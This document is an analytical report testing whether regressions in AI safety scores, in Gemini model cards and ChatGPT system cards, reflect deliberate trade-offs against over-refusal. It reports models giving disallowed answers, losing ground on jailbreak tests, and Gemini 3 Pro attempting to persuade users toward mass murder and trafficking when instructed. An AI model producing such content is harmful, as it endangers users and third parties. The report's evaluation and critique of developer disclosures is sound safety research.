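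In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, Mowshowitz (2026) compared the old and new texts and found that the red lines, which cover harms such as terrorism and biological weapons, had not changed. If a later model helps more with those harms, the update is not evidence that OpenAI intended it. Mowshowitz also complains that many of the new examples have obvious answers and teach little about difficult cases. This makes them less useful for the test, because a higher threshold should mostly affect difficult cases.

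The date of a Spec rule matters as much as its wording. OpenAI usually writes the Spec to describe behaviour zero to three months ahead of its current models, so a new rule and a new model can appear at about the same time. When training accidentally teaches a model behaviour that contradicts the Spec, OpenAI treats this as a serious bug and may fix it by changing either the model or the Spec. A rule that appears after a regression could therefore be a response to it. OpenAI publishes dated versions of the Spec, so outsiders can see whether the rule or the regression became public first, but not when OpenAI's staff first saw the test results.

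A developer may have had a goal that it didn't publish. OpenAI notes that its public Spec may not include every detail of what it intends. Even when a developer has published a goal, it may not have chosen the worse safety scores. According to Anthropic's *Claude's new constitution* (2026), the document directly shapes Claude's behaviour, but Claude's outputs might not always match it. A developer could aim for fewer refusals and get the harmful answers by accident. The strongest record would state the harm the developer accepted as well as the benefit it wanted, for instance that the company would accept harmful answers to up to 10% of harmful medical requests in order to refuse fewer than 5% of harmless ones. Developers have few outside standards that encourage such precision. Kembery, Lambert and colleagues (2026), in *Emerging International Best Practices for AI Model Specs*, found little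 independent guidance on how to write these documents.

In a specification published six months before Model Q's release, the developer asked for detailed answers about drug doses and for violent scenes in fiction, but did not mention fraud. This is evidence that the developer deliberately reduced refusals on medicine and fiction, but it doesn't show whether the developer had accepted the extra harmful answers.

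### What outsiders can check

| Test | Q on medicine and fiction | Q on fraud | Who can run it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Over-refusal fell | Pass: 12% to 4% and 10% to 4% | Fail: still 5% | Outsiders, if the old model is still available |
| 2. Harm stayed within the old curve | Pass: 9% and 11%, with about 14% predicted for each | Fail: 8%, with 4% predicted | Outsiders, if the old model is still available |
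| 3. Harm rose only where refusals were relaxed | Pass | Fail | Outsiders, once the developer names the topics |
| 4. New violations were borderline | Pass: 81 of 90 | Fail: 10 of 40 | Outsiders on their own prompts; the developer on its own |
| 5. Moving the threshold back restores both scores | Pass | Fail: needs about 10% over-refusal | Outsiders by system prompt; the developer by retraining |
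| 6. Unrelated weaknesses did not grow | Pass | Fail in long conversations | Outsiders, if the old model is still available |
| 7. The developer wrote the goal down first | Pass for fewer refusals; no record of the accepted cost | Fail | Anyone, if published; otherwise the developer |

The trade-off explanation accounts well for what happened in medicine and fiction but poorly for what happened in fraud. A real case is unlikely to divide so neatly. The tests also don't deserve equal weight. Passing test 1 is necessary when the claimed benefit is less over-refusal, but it is only weak evidence about cause. Test 2, done topic by topic, is the most informative test outsiders can run. The controlled version of test 5 would be stronger, but it depends on the developer.

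When outsiders test a model, they also test any separate filter the company runs with it, and they often can't tell which of the two refused. If the company loosened the filter when it released the new model, the error rates would reflect both changes. Those rates are enough to judge what users receive, but to find out whether retraining caused the change, the developer would have to run the tests without the filter.

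### The Artificial Analysis Safety Index

The index that Artificial Analysis launched on 1 December 2026 combines five evaluations. Four adapt public tests: OR-Bench-AA, FORTRESS-AA, Iris Safety-AA and CyberSecEval-AA. Artificial Analysis developed the fifth, AA-Safety-Adversarial, to test whether models still refuse when faced with common adversarial techniques. The launch charts drew on a pool of 56 models.

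The design meets an important requirement of test 1, because the harmful and harmless requests concern the same types of harm. Artificial Analysis's index is a weighted mean of the share of harmful requests that a model refuses and the share of harmless ones that it answers. The first share counts for more because the harms are so serious. Higher is better for both shares and for the index.

The weighting makes the index useful for choosing a model but less useful for testing the trade-off explanation. Suppose, for illustration, that refusing harmful requests counts twice as much as answering harmless ones. Four invented models would then score as follows:

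| | Harmful requests refused | Harmless requests answered | Combined score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old model | 95% | 90% | 93.3 |
| Model R | 91% | 98% | 93.3 |
| Model S | 81% | 98% | 86.7 |
| Model T | 85% | 90% | 86.7 |

Model R scores the same as the old model, although it answers 9% of harmful requests where the old one answered 5%. The combined score doesn't show that R answers more harmful requests in exchange for refusing fewer harmless ones, which some users would never have accepted. Models S and T also share a score. S is what the old model would become if the developer only raised its threshold, while T answers no more harmless requests than the old model and has become worse at recognizing harmful ones. To tell S from T, a reader needs separate rates for harmful and harmless requests.

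The choice of harms is a further limit. Artificial Analysis deliberately began with harms that almost everyone condemns and that have no legitimate use. It covers areas including offensive hacking, child safety, self-harm, and chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. It left out areas where the right answer is a matter of judgement, such as bias and manipulation, or depends heavily on context, such as data privacy. It plans to add more nuanced harms later.

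This is a sensible starting point for a standard that many companies can agree on. But developers usually give the trade-off explanation for requests whose purpose is unclear, where test 4 leads us to expect most of the new violations. Models P and Q would score the same on an index made up only of requests like those in the weapons topic, although Q gives harmful answers to 7.5% of all the harmful requests and P to only 4.25%. A model's score on the Safety Index could therefore hold steady even if reducing refusals had made the model less safe on other requests. If a model refused far fewer of the index's harmful requests, that would be harder to defend as a trade-off, even if over-refusal had also fallen, because few people would accept more help with biological weapons in return for fewer needless refusals.

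For the index, Artificial Analysis tests proprietary models through their developers' own services, which may include filters, but runs models with public weights itself, without safety classifiers. This reflects what a determined user could do with each kind of model. If a proprietary model's score changes between versions, the change could come from the filter, the model or both.

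## Did Gemini 2.5 Flash give up safety for instruction-following?

Gemini 2.5 Flash probably gave up some safety for instruction-following on written prompts, but Google's figures don't support the same conclusion for prompts with images. Google released a preview of the model in April 2025 and the final version in June. It compared both with Gemini 2.0 Flash, and the results below are the differences in percentage points. Lower is better for violations, and higher is better for tone and instruction-following.

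| | Preview | Final version | Change from preview to final |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violations, text | +4.1 | +8.7 | +4.6 |
| Violations, several languages | −0.49 | +1.55 | +2.04 |
| Violations, images | +9.6 | +12.9 | +3.3 |
| Tone of refusals | +10.1 | +12.7 | +2.6 |
| Instruction-following | +30.1 | +33.5 | +3.4 |

The preview broke the rules on text and images more often than 2.0 Flash did, and the final version did worse than the preview on all three kinds of violation. The preview already had nearly all of the gain in instruction-following. Google published no over-refusal rate for either version, and we can't tell from its instruction-following score, which is meant to credit only safe answers, how much of the gain came from fewer refusals.

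### Gemini 2.0 had been too cautious

Google didn't say in the model card that the new models' greater willingness to answer had caused the worse scores. It came closer in its technical report on the model family, *Gemini 2.5* (2025), where it wrote that its 2.0 models were substantially safer than the 1.5 models but "over-refused on a wide variety of benign user requests". It had worked on instruction-following in Gemini 2.5 specifically to reduce those refusals, and it added that the change "can impact our automated safety scores".

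The technical report compares both 2.0 Flash and 2.5 Flash with an older model, Gemini 1.5 Flash. Subtracting one result from the other gives a second estimate of how 2.5 Flash differs from 2.0 Flash:

| | 2.0 Flash against 1.5 Flash | 2.5 Flash against 1.5 Flash | Implied change from 2.0 to 2.5 | Change in the model card |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Violations, text (English in the report) | −12.7 | −8.2 | +4.5 | +8.7 |
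| Violations, several languages | −7.8 | +1.1 | +8.9 | +1.55 |
| Violations, images | +5.2 | +6.4 | +1.2 | +12.9 |
| Instruction-following | −13.2 | +13.6 | +26.8 | +33.5 |

Google's account fits the English results well. From 1.5 Flash to 2.0 Flash, violations fell and instruction-following got worse. From 2.0 Flash to 2.5 Flash, violations rose by about a third as much as they had fallen, and instruction-following improved by more than it had dropped. Gemini 2.5 Flash therefore did better than 1.5 Flash on both measures, as one would expect if Google had made 2.0 Flash too cautious and then corrected that in a better model.

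The image results don't fit this explanation. Gemini 2.0 Flash broke the image rules more often than 1.5 Flash even though it followed instructions less well, so the problem with images began before Google set out to reduce refusals.

The two documents also disagree about how much safety 2.5 Flash lost. The technical report implies that image violations rose by 1.2 points, while the card puts the rise at 12.9. For several languages, the report has the larger figure. Google had updated its text tests for the report and warned that those results weren't comparable with earlier ones, but it gave no such warning about the image results, where the gap is widest. Part of the gap could come from the units, because the card gives percentage points and the report doesn't specify whether its percentages are points or relative changes. All three kinds of violation rose between 2.0 Flash and 2.5 Flash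 in both documents, but the size of each rise is much less certain.

### A threshold shift could produce the text figures

The last two months of work on 2.5 Flash seem to have improved instruction-following too little to justify the added text violations. Up to the preview, text violations rose by about 0.14 points for each point gained in instruction-following. Between the preview and the final version, they rose by about 1.35 points for each point gained, roughly ten times as much.

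That alone doesn't refute the trade-off explanation, because a trade-off curve gets steeper as over-refusal falls. To see whether it could get steep enough, suppose that the whole gain in instruction-following came from harmless requests that the model stopped refusing. Google published only differences, so the starting rates below are invented. All three cases match its 8.7-point rise in text violations and its 33.5-point gain:

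| | Harmful requests answered, 2.0 Flash | Harmless requests refused, 2.0 Flash | Harmful requests answered, 2.5 Flash | Harmless requests refused, 2.5 Flash | Harmful answers predicted by 2.0 Flash's curve |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only the threshold moved | 0.2% | 36.5% | 8.9% | 3.0% | 9% |
| Discrimination got worse | 0.5% | 70% | 9.2% | 36.5% | 4% |
| Discrimination improved | 10% | 40% | 18.7% | 6.5% | 49% |

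In the first case, a threshold shift would have raised harmful answers by about 4.2 points up to the preview and another 4.5 points after it. Google reported increases of 4.1 and 4.6 points, so even the increase after the preview could have come from the threshold shift alone.

In the second case, the threshold accounts for less than half of the rise, and the rest is a loss of safety with no benefit to users. In the third, 2.5 Flash is much better than its predecessor at telling harmful requests from harmless ones, although its published harm score is worse. Google could show which case is closest to the truth by publishing both models' rates of harmful answers and needless refusals.

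### Other Gemini 2.5 models did better on images

A month after the final version of 2.5 Flash, Google released a smaller and cheaper model with the same emphasis on instruction-following. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite Model Card* (2025) compares it with 2.0 Flash-Lite, both with and without "thinking", a setting that makes the model reason before it answers:

| | Flash-Lite without thinking | Flash-Lite with thinking | 2.5 Flash, final version |
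|---|---|---|---|
| Violations, text | +1.2 | +3.7 | +8.7 |
| Violations, several languages | +1.7 | +1.1 | +1.55 |
| Violations, images | −0.4 | −5.6 | +12.9 |
| Instruction-following | +29.7 | +32.0 | +33.5 |

With thinking on, Flash-Lite improved nearly as much at instruction-following as 2.5 Flash did, while its text violations rose less than half as much. Its starting point may explain some of the difference. *Gemini 2.5* reports that 2.0 Flash-Lite followed instructions less well than 2.0 Flash and broke the text rules slightly less often. A more cautious model starts on a flatter part of its trade-off curve, where reducing refusals adds fewer violations.

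But the starting point doesn't explain the image results. 2.0 Flash-Lite and 2.0 Flash had almost the same rate of image violations, 4.6 and 5.2 points higher than 1.5 Flash. Violations then fell in 2.5 Flash-Lite and rose in 2.5 Flash, while instruction-following improved about as much in both. This is good evidence that better instruction-following didn't require 2.5 Flash's extra image violations.

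Flash-Lite's thinking setting supports the same conclusion. Turning it on raised instruction-following by 2.3 points and text violations by 2.5, close to the ratio in the last step of 2.5 Flash. Image violations fell by 5.2 points. With this change, instruction-following traded off against text safety but not against image safety.

Google also improved instruction-following in the larger Gemini 2.5 Pro without increasing text violations, during the same spring in which Flash's last gains came with many more violations. Google reported that between the March and May 2025 versions, 2.5 Pro's lead over 1.5 Pro in instruction-following grew from 4.3 to 10.9 points. Both versions also had fewer violations than 1.5 Pro, by a margin that grew from 7.0 to 8.6 points for text and from 0.8 to 2.8 points for images. Google may not have been able to do the same for Flash, because what works in a large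 model may fail in a small one.

### "False positives or not egregious"

Google argued that the lost points mattered little. It reviewed the losses manually and found that nearly all were false positives or mild violations. They clustered around explicit requests for sexually suggestive or hateful content, mostly in creative work such as historical fiction.

If that is right, the violations are roughly the kind a trade-off would produce. A novelist's request for a convincing speech by a fascist character is borderline. An overcautious model would often refuse it, but someone who wants propaganda could make the same request and call it fiction. Google published none of the flagged answers, so outsiders can't judge how many were reasonable fiction.

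Google has since used the same sentence about false positives in its cards for Gemini 3 Pro, 3 Flash, 3.5 Flash, 3.7 Flash and 3.8 Flash. Compared with their predecessors, these models range from 10.4 points fewer text violations to slightly more, so readers can learn little about any one model from the sentence. The 2.5 Flash version was more informative because it named the topics where the losses occurred, which Google no longer does in the later cards.

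In *Gemini 2.5*, Google added that it had seen no increase in violations outside those creative contexts. Its automated red teaming gives some reason for doubt. In these tests, Gemini models acted as attackers, trying to make a target model break a rule or give an unhelpful answer, and other Gemini models judged the results. Unlike the model cards, the technical report gives actual rates here, and lower is better for both:

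| | 1.5 Flash | 2.0 Flash | 2.5 Flash | 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous-content violations | 38.3% | 25.2% | 26.9% | 24.3% |
| Helpfulness violations | 9.5% | 8.1% | 6.6% | 6.1% |

Dangerous content includes the promotion of suicide and instructions for causing real-world harm, which are very different from suggestive historical fiction. The rate for dangerous content rose by 1.7 points between 2.0 Flash and 2.5 Flash. The rise could be chance. A test would need about 10,000 attacks on each model to detect a difference of that size reliably, and Google didn't publish how many attacks it ran.

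If the rise is real, it looks more like a trade-off than a decline in the model's ability to tell harmful requests from harmless ones. On 2.0 Flash's curve, 2.5 Flash's level of helpfulness corresponds to a dangerous-content violation rate of about 29%, and 2.5 Flash's actual rate was lower. This comparison treats helpfulness violations as needless refusals, which is only roughly right. It is also loose because the attackers adapt to each target, so the two models didn't face the same prompts.

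### The held-out tests found no loss

Google also runs assurance evaluations, in which staff outside the model's development team test it with prompts they keep from the developers, so the developers can't train the model to pass. On these tests, Google found that 2.5 Flash was about as safe as 2.0 Flash. *Gemini 2.5* reports that the 2.5 family as a whole had lower violation rates than the 1.5 and 2.0 families for most kinds of input. Violations were relatively more common with images, though Google described the overall rates as low.

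A broad 8.7-point rise in violations should have shown up on a good set of held-out prompts. Its absence favours Google's view that the loss was narrow, or that the graders exaggerated it. But Google gave no figures for these tests, didn't define "similar", and cautioned that changes to the prompts make strict comparisons between model families difficult.

The held-out result also makes it less clear that Google knowingly accepted worse safety. The company's Responsibility and Safety Council made the release decisions, and the data Google says it reviewed came from the assurance evaluations. If those showed no meaningful loss, the council may not have thought it was giving up any safety. The evidence that Google intended to reduce refusals is stronger. In May 2025, before it finished 2.5 Flash, it named over-refusal as a main limitation of 2.5 Pro. It did not publish how many extra violations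 it would tolerate in return for fewer refusals.

### What SpeechMap can add

SpeechMap, an open research project, asks models to write contentious speech and classifies each response as complete, evasive or a denial. Its subject matter overlaps with the hateful content that Google named, but it measures how often models comply and doesn't check their answers against a developer's policy. A higher score could mean that a model stopped refusing legitimate political arguments, began to write hate speech, or both.

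When SpeechMap introduced an index of how willing developers' recent models were to write controversial material, Google ranked seventh of 19, well ahead of OpenAI at 16th and Anthropic at 18th. A ranking of companies can't show whether 2.5 Flash was more willing than 2.0 Flash, or whether its additional answers were harmful.

SpeechMap's data are more useful for showing how much a model's score can depend on the grader. The project later replaced its grader, GPT-4o, with Grok-4.1-fast and rescored the same 569,000 responses from 269 models. The overall share of complete answers changed by only 0.14 percentage points, but for Gemma 3 27B, one of Google's models with public weights, the share fell from 82.5% to 74.6%. That 7.9-point drop is almost as large as the rise in 2.5 Flash's text violations. Google used the same tests for both Flash models, which avoids the most obvious version of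 this problem, but a grader can still suit one model's style better than another's.

### Later Gemini models

With Gemini 3 Pro in November 2025, Google began to publish the figure that was missing for 2.5 Flash, unjustified refusals, in place of instruction-following. In this table lower is better throughout:

| Model | Compared with | Violations, text | Violations, several languages | Violations, images | Unjustified refusals |
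|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro, November 2025 | 2.5 Pro | −10.4 | +0.2 | +3.1 | +3.7 |
| Gemini 3 Flash, December 2025 | 2.5 Flash | −3.1 | +0.1 | −2.3 | −10.4 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash, May 2026 | 3 Flash | −3.9 | −2.6 | 0 | +0.8 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash, August 2026 | 3.6 Flash | +1.17 | −0.48 | 0 | +0.84 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, September 2026 | 3.7 Flash | −0.4 | +5.4 | 0 | +1.1 |

The differences Google reports between successive models can't be added together, because Google keeps changing its tests and warns in its model cards that the results aren't comparable with earlier ones. Gemini 2.5 Flash had 8.7 points more text violations than 2.0 Flash, and 3 Flash had 3.1 points fewer than 2.5 Flash, but this doesn't show that 3 Flash is 5.6 points worse than 2.0 Flash. A reported difference can also change a lot between reports. In May 2025, Google reported that 2.5 Pro had 8.6 points fewer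 text violations than 1.5 Pro and 2.8 points fewer image violations. In the technical report, 2.5 Pro had only 0.9 points fewer text violations and 1.8 points more image violations. Google had updated both the model and the text tests in between, so readers can't tell how much each contributed to the changes.

Gemini 3 Flash is the clearest improvement in the series. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Flash Model Card* (2025) reports fewer text and image violations and far fewer unjustified refusals than 2.5 Flash. Shifting the refusal threshold alone can't reduce both violations and refusals, so the new model must be better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones or at answering them safely.

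The same result casts some doubt on the favourable reading of 2.5 Flash. A refusal rate can't fall below zero, so 2.5 Flash must have refused at least 10.4% of the borderline prompts in the December test. The threshold shift that matched Google's text figures well was based on 2.5 Flash refusing only 3% of harmless requests. If the rate was 10.5% instead, a threshold shift with the same total increase in violations would have added about 6 points before the preview and only 2.5 after it, but Google reported 4.1 and 4.6. Safety would then have fallen more in the final step than a threshold shift can explain. This is only a hint, because the December prompts were different and following instructions isn't the same as accepting borderline requests.

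Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* (2025) reports more mixed results, with fewer text violations but more image violations and more unjustified refusals. A lower threshold for refusing would produce both the drop in text violations and the rise in unjustified refusals, so on text this could be the trade-off in reverse. It wouldn't explain the rise in image violations unless the model became less cautious about images while becoming more cautious about text.

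An outside test found a much more serious problem with the same model. In *Revisiting Frontier LLMs' Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics*, Kowal, Timm and colleagues (2026) instructed models to persuade a user of harmful ideas, including some that promoted mass murder and human trafficking. Gemini 2.5 Pro had tried in 35% of cases, but Gemini 3 Pro tried in almost all cases. Shortening the instructions reduced Gemini 3 Pro's rate only to 75%. OpenAI's GPT-5.1 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 stayed below 10%.

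Gemini 3 Pro did what its instructions demanded, so greater obedience might describe its behavior, but fewer unjustified refusals can't justify it. These requests aren't borderline, and Google's own tests found more unjustified refusals in 3 Pro. Attempts to persuade also fell from about 90% at the low reasoning setting to about 25% at the high one. Google's text tests could still have shown a 10.4-point improvement, because models that refuse direct requests for help with a crime may agree to persuade somebody else to commit it.

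Kowal and colleagues also found that Gemini 2.0 Flash attempted nearly all the harmful persuasion requests, so the model Google considered too cautious with harmless users was not cautious in general. Across successive Gemini Pro releases, the rate of harmful attempts rose and fell without a trend, which is hard to reconcile with Google steadily adjusting one threshold.

The 2026 models changed less from one version to the next. Google DeepMind reported that 3.5 Flash had fewer text and multilingual violations than 3 Flash, but its rate of unjustified refusals was 0.8 points higher. This could reflect slightly more caution, a better ability to tell harmful requests from harmless ones, or both. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.6 Flash* describes further improvements in text and multilingual safety, with unjustified refusals still low and a slightly worse tone. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.7 Flash*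 (2026) reports that text violations and unjustified refusals both rose by about one point. Google said the model performed similarly to its predecessor, and differences this small may well be due to chance.

Google DeepMind's summaries can be less precise than its figures. Its *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* describes that model as outperforming Gemini 3 Pro on safety, though text violations rose by 0.10 points. That rise is too small to cause concern, but it isn't an improvement.

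The results in Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.8 Flash* (2026) are harder to dismiss. Violations across several languages rose by 5.4 points and unjustified refusals by 1.1. If the two tests cover comparable requests, a shift in the model's refusal threshold can't explain both increases. Google acknowledged that safety in languages other than English had "regressed slightly" but didn't call it a trade-off. Its human testers, who work outside the development team, found content safety similar to or better than 3.7 Flash's.

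But the tests may not be comparable. If Google measures unjustified refusals mainly in English, the model may have become slightly more cautious in English, where text violations fell by 0.4 points, and less cautious in other languages. Or it may have become worse at recognizing harmful requests in those languages. Google could distinguish between these explanations by publishing unjustified refusals for each language, since a trade-off would require these refusals to have fallen in the languages where violations rose.

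## Do ChatGPT's worse scores fall where refusals were relaxed?

OpenAI publishes ChatGPT's safety scores by topic, so outsiders can check whether they fell on the topics where OpenAI reported fewer refusals. Mostly they did not. When OpenAI released GPT-5.2 Instant in December 2025, it named one topic on which the model refused less, sexualized text, and the score for sexual content rose slightly. The large drops were in the scores for hate, harassment and jailbreaks.

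The Instant models are the fast models that handle most everyday ChatGPT conversations. OpenAI replaced them every two or three months and usually rescored the older ones when it did, so their safety scores are easier to track over time than Gemini's.

### A test made of old failures

OpenAI calls its main set of harmful prompts the Production Benchmarks. It scores models on "not_unsafe", the share of answers that contain nothing its policy on the subject disallows. A refusal counts as a pass, so the score doesn't measure over-refusal.

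According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.1 Instant and GPT-5.1 Thinking System Card Addendum* (2025), the company introduced this set because its models were scoring close to full marks on the older tests. The addendum describes the conversations as closer to a worst case than to ordinary use. They are typically very long, and their earlier turns contain bad answers from a past model. To pass, the new model has to depart from what it appears to have written earlier. That could be harder for a model that follows a conversation more closely, which is one way better instruction-following might lower a harm score.

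### GPT-5.2 Instant got worse on the wrong subjects

The first three columns below compare GPT-5.2 Instant with its predecessor. The last column shows the change between the same two models' Thinking versions, which reason before they answer.

| | GPT-5.1 Instant | GPT-5.2 Instant | Change in points, Instant | Change in points, Thinking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jailbreaks | 0.976 | 0.878 | −9.8 | +1.6 |
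| Hate | 0.897 | 0.802 | −9.5 | +9.9 |
| Harassment | 0.836 | 0.770 | −6.6 | +11.0 |
| Illicit behaviour | 0.853 | 0.827 | −2.6 | +9.7 |
| Sexual content involving minors | 0.957 | 0.935 | −2.2 | +3.5 |
| Emotional reliance | 0.945 | 0.938 | −0.7 | +17.0 |
| Personal data | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0 | +3.5 |
| Violence | 0.938 | 0.946 | +0.8 | +2.3 |
| Sexual content | 0.917 | 0.927 | +1.0 | +1.3 |
| Extremism | 0.989 | 1.000 | +1.1 | 0 |
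| Self-harm | 0.925 | 0.938 | +1.3 | +2.6 |
| Mental health | 0.883 | 0.995 | +11.2 | +23.1 |

The share of disallowed answers nearly doubled on hate, from 10.3% to 19.8%, and rose fivefold on jailbreaks, from 2.4% to 12.2%. In its summary of the topic scores, OpenAI described the GPT-5.2 models as generally on par with or better than their predecessors, and did not discuss the lower scores on hate and harassment.

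OpenAI's only statement about refusals was that GPT-5.2 Instant usually refused requests for sexualized writing less often than before. OpenAI said that, in its testing, this did not seem to affect other disallowed sexual content or content involving minors. The change can't explain the 2.2-point fall in the score on minors unless that finding is wrong, in which case hardly anyone would accept the fall in exchange for fewer refusals. Some of the harassment loss might come from sexualized insults, but it is hard to see how a greater willingness to write erotica would explain the losses on hate or illicit behaviour.

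The change might have spread to other kinds of refusal, since Joad and colleagues found that different kinds are connected inside a model. But then the sexual-content score should have fallen too. It may have stayed up because the Production Benchmarks, which come from older models' failures, include few of the requests that GPT-5.2 Instant had started accepting. OpenAI noticed the model's greater willingness to accept them in separate internal tests.

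OpenAI also called the extra willingness an "issue" rather than a benefit, and added safeguards to ChatGPT, for adults as well as minors, to "mitigate this behavior". It would have had little reason to build a filter against the behavior if it had relaxed refusals on purpose.

In the same table, GPT-5.2 Thinking improved by about 10 points on hate and harassment. That counts against another defence, that OpenAI had loosened its rules on those subjects and the grader was still applying the old ones. The Thinking model had more room to improve because it started from lower scores than the Instant model, but a looser policy would have tended to lower its scores too.

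The jailbreak figures should be read with more caution. OpenAI inserted known jailbreaks into harmful prompts, using an adaptation of a public test called StrongReject, and dropped the prompts that all its models handled safely. GPT-5.1 Instant's score is 0.976, the same as in the November card, which does not mention this filtering. If OpenAI filtered the prompts only after November and reused the old score, GPT-5.2 Instant was given a harder test than its predecessor, and the change in test accounts for some of the 9.8-point drop. OpenAI attributed part of the drop to its grader and said the real regression was in illicit behaviour, which again is a different category from sexualized text.

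### GPT-5.3 Instant promised fewer caveats

In March 2026 OpenAI introduced GPT-5.3 Instant as a model that reduced "unnecessary dead ends, caveats, and overly declarative phrasing". VentureBeat quoted its complaint that the previous model could seem "overly cautious or preachy, particularly around sensitive topics". Four harm scores fell, and OpenAI gave three different explanations:

| | GPT-5.2 Instant | GPT-5.3 Instant | OpenAI's explanation |
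|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual content | 0.926 | 0.866 | System-level safeguards in ChatGPT are meant to limit it |
| Self-harm | 0.923 | 0.895 | Online tests showed no increase in bad answers |
| Graphic violence | 0.852 | 0.781 | Low statistical significance |
| Violent illicit behaviour | 0.965 | 0.926 | Low statistical significance |

OpenAI does not call any of these regressions a trade-off, though a reader could easily infer one by comparing the launch promise with the table. The promise is too general to show whether scores worsened where refusals were relaxed, because "sensitive topics" covers every row.

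Removing caveats may have lowered the self-harm score. Some users find caveats preachy, but one in an answer about self-harm may direct a desperate user to a crisis line, and removing it could turn an acceptable answer into a violation. OpenAI did not say whether this had happened. The lower score on sexual content can't reflect a relaxation that OpenAI wanted, because a spokesperson had said that the model does not support adult material.

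As for the safeguards, OpenAI published no figure for how much disallowed content they catch, and it described them only for ChatGPT.

### OpenAI's later cards repeat the comparisons

OpenAI has published several of the same comparisons between models more than once. In May 2026 it replaced GPT-5.3 Instant with GPT-5.5 Instant (there was no 5.4) and rescored the three earlier models in OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026). It rescored two of the line again in OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), the August card for the models that took over from GPT-5.5 Instant. Each row below gives the change in points from the older model to the newer one:

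| Models | Card | Sexual content | Sexual content involving minors | Hate | Self-harm | Gore |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5.1 to 5.2 | December 2025 | +1.0 | −2.2 | −9.5 | +1.3 | +0.8 |
| 5.1 to 5.2 | March 2026 | −0.4 | – | −10.8 | +4.9 | −3.7 |
| 5.1 to 5.2 | May 2026 | +0.8 | −1.6 | −7.1 | +10.0 | −7.8 |
| 5.2 to 5.3 | March 2026 | −6.0 | – | +1.7 | −2.8 | −7.1 |
| 5.2 to 5.3 | May 2026 | −8.3 | −6.3 | +5.2 | −5.2 | +10.1 |
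| 5.3 to 5.5 | May 2026 | −5.1 | −3.5 | −7.7 | −0.6 | −16.4 |
| 5.3 to 5.5 | August 2026 | −5.2 | −4.3 | 0 | −0.2 | −20.8 |

The repeats aren't fully independent, because the prompts probably overlap. The models may also have changed. In March, OpenAI tested the version of GPT-5.3 Instant it had shipped on 26 February, and in later cards it tested whichever version was current. By May it had merged harassment into hate and renamed its violence category "gore". Even so, a fall that recurs with new prompts and graders is much more likely to be real.

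GPT-5.2 Instant shows the same mismatch in all three comparisons. Its score on hate fell by at least 7 points in each, while its score on sexual content barely moved. GPT-5.3 Instant's scores on sexual content and self-harm fell both times, and by more the second time. Its score on graphic violence fell by 7.1 points the first time but rose by 10.1 the second, so OpenAI was right in March to discount the fall. The other fall that OpenAI discounted, on violent illicit behaviour, was almost as large the second time, at 3.4 points instead of 3.9.

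In the May comparison, GPT-5.3 Instant's scores fell mainly on sexual content, self-harm and minors, while its scores on hate and gore improved. If OpenAI had made the model more willing to answer on all subjects, the hate and gore scores should have fallen too, because novelists and historians also meet needless refusals on those subjects.

The March card had no separate row for sexual content involving minors. In May's scoring, GPT-5.3 Instant was 6.3 points worse than its predecessor in that category, a larger drop than the one on self-harm that OpenAI did acknowledge.

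### A slow decline can pass every test

For GPT-5.5 Instant, OpenAI used an exact McNemar test to mark which changes were statistically significant. The test uses only the prompts where one model passed and the other failed. If the models are equally safe, each should pass about half of these prompts, and the test gives the probability of a split at least as uneven as the one observed. OpenAI found two significant changes, lower scores on gore and sexual content, and called every other category comparable.

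The label "comparable" is generous for some of these scores. Extremism fell from 1.000 to 0.943. The published extremism scores are consistent with a set of only 53 prompts, which would mean the model failed three prompts that its predecessor had passed. If the two models were equally safe, three prompts on which they differed would all favor the same model a quarter of the time. In a set that small, the fall would be significant only if the model failed at least six prompts that its predecessor had passed, a loss of 11 points. The 7.7-point fall on hate wasn't significant either, and it vanished when OpenAI scored the models again in August, so the label can also be right.

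OpenAI also judges each release only against its immediate predecessor. In the May table, the scores for sexual content involving minors fall from 0.924 for GPT-5.1 Instant to 0.908, 0.845 and finally 0.810 for GPT-5.5 Instant. OpenAI tested only the last drop and found it not significant, but over the whole series the failure rate rose from 7.6% to 19.0%. When a developer compares each model only with the last one, safety can decline a great deal without any single drop being significant, and the developer never has to explain what it gained in exchange.

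OpenAI responded to the lower score on sexual content by citing the same system-level safeguard as before. On gore, it cited protections for users it believes may be under 18, which don't explain the change for adults.

Then it fixed most of the problem within weeks. All the scores below come from the August card:

| | GPT-5.5 Instant | May update | June update | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-5.6 Luna |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
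| Sexual content | 0.836 | 0.989 | 0.970 | 0.914 | 0.974 |
| Sexual content involving minors | 0.829 | 0.991 | 0.939 | 0.922 | 0.966 |
| Gore | 0.604 | 0.797 | 0.827 | 0.765 | 0.865 |
| Self-harm | 0.844 | 0.875 | 0.937 | 0.934 | 0.932 |

The May update cut failures on sexual content from 16.4% to 1.1%, and no other harm score in the table got worse. If the over-refusal rate stayed the same, the original loss was avoidable, and a few more weeks of work before release would have spared users most of it. But the updated model may have refused far more romance fiction, in which case the small declines in June and August would be the result of OpenAI easing a fix that was too strict. An over-refusal rate for each version would show which explanation is right, but the August card doesn't include one alongside the harm scores.

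OpenAI acknowledged significant differences between GPT-5.6 Sol and the June update on sexual content and gore, and again cited the safeguard and the protections for teenagers. Luna, a smaller model released the same day, scored better than Sol on both. The release therefore didn't require worse scores in these categories, though Luna may also refuse more.

### What "no increase online" can rule out

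OpenAI's other recurring explanation is that a worse score on its offline tests did not show up in its online tests. In the online tests, it gives the new model to some ChatGPT users before launch and measures how often bad answers occur in their real conversations. It used this explanation for self-harm in March and in August. In the August case, which was starker, 9.9% of GPT-5.6 Sol's messages broke the self-harm policy in simulated long conversations with an adversarial user, up from 3.3% for the June update.

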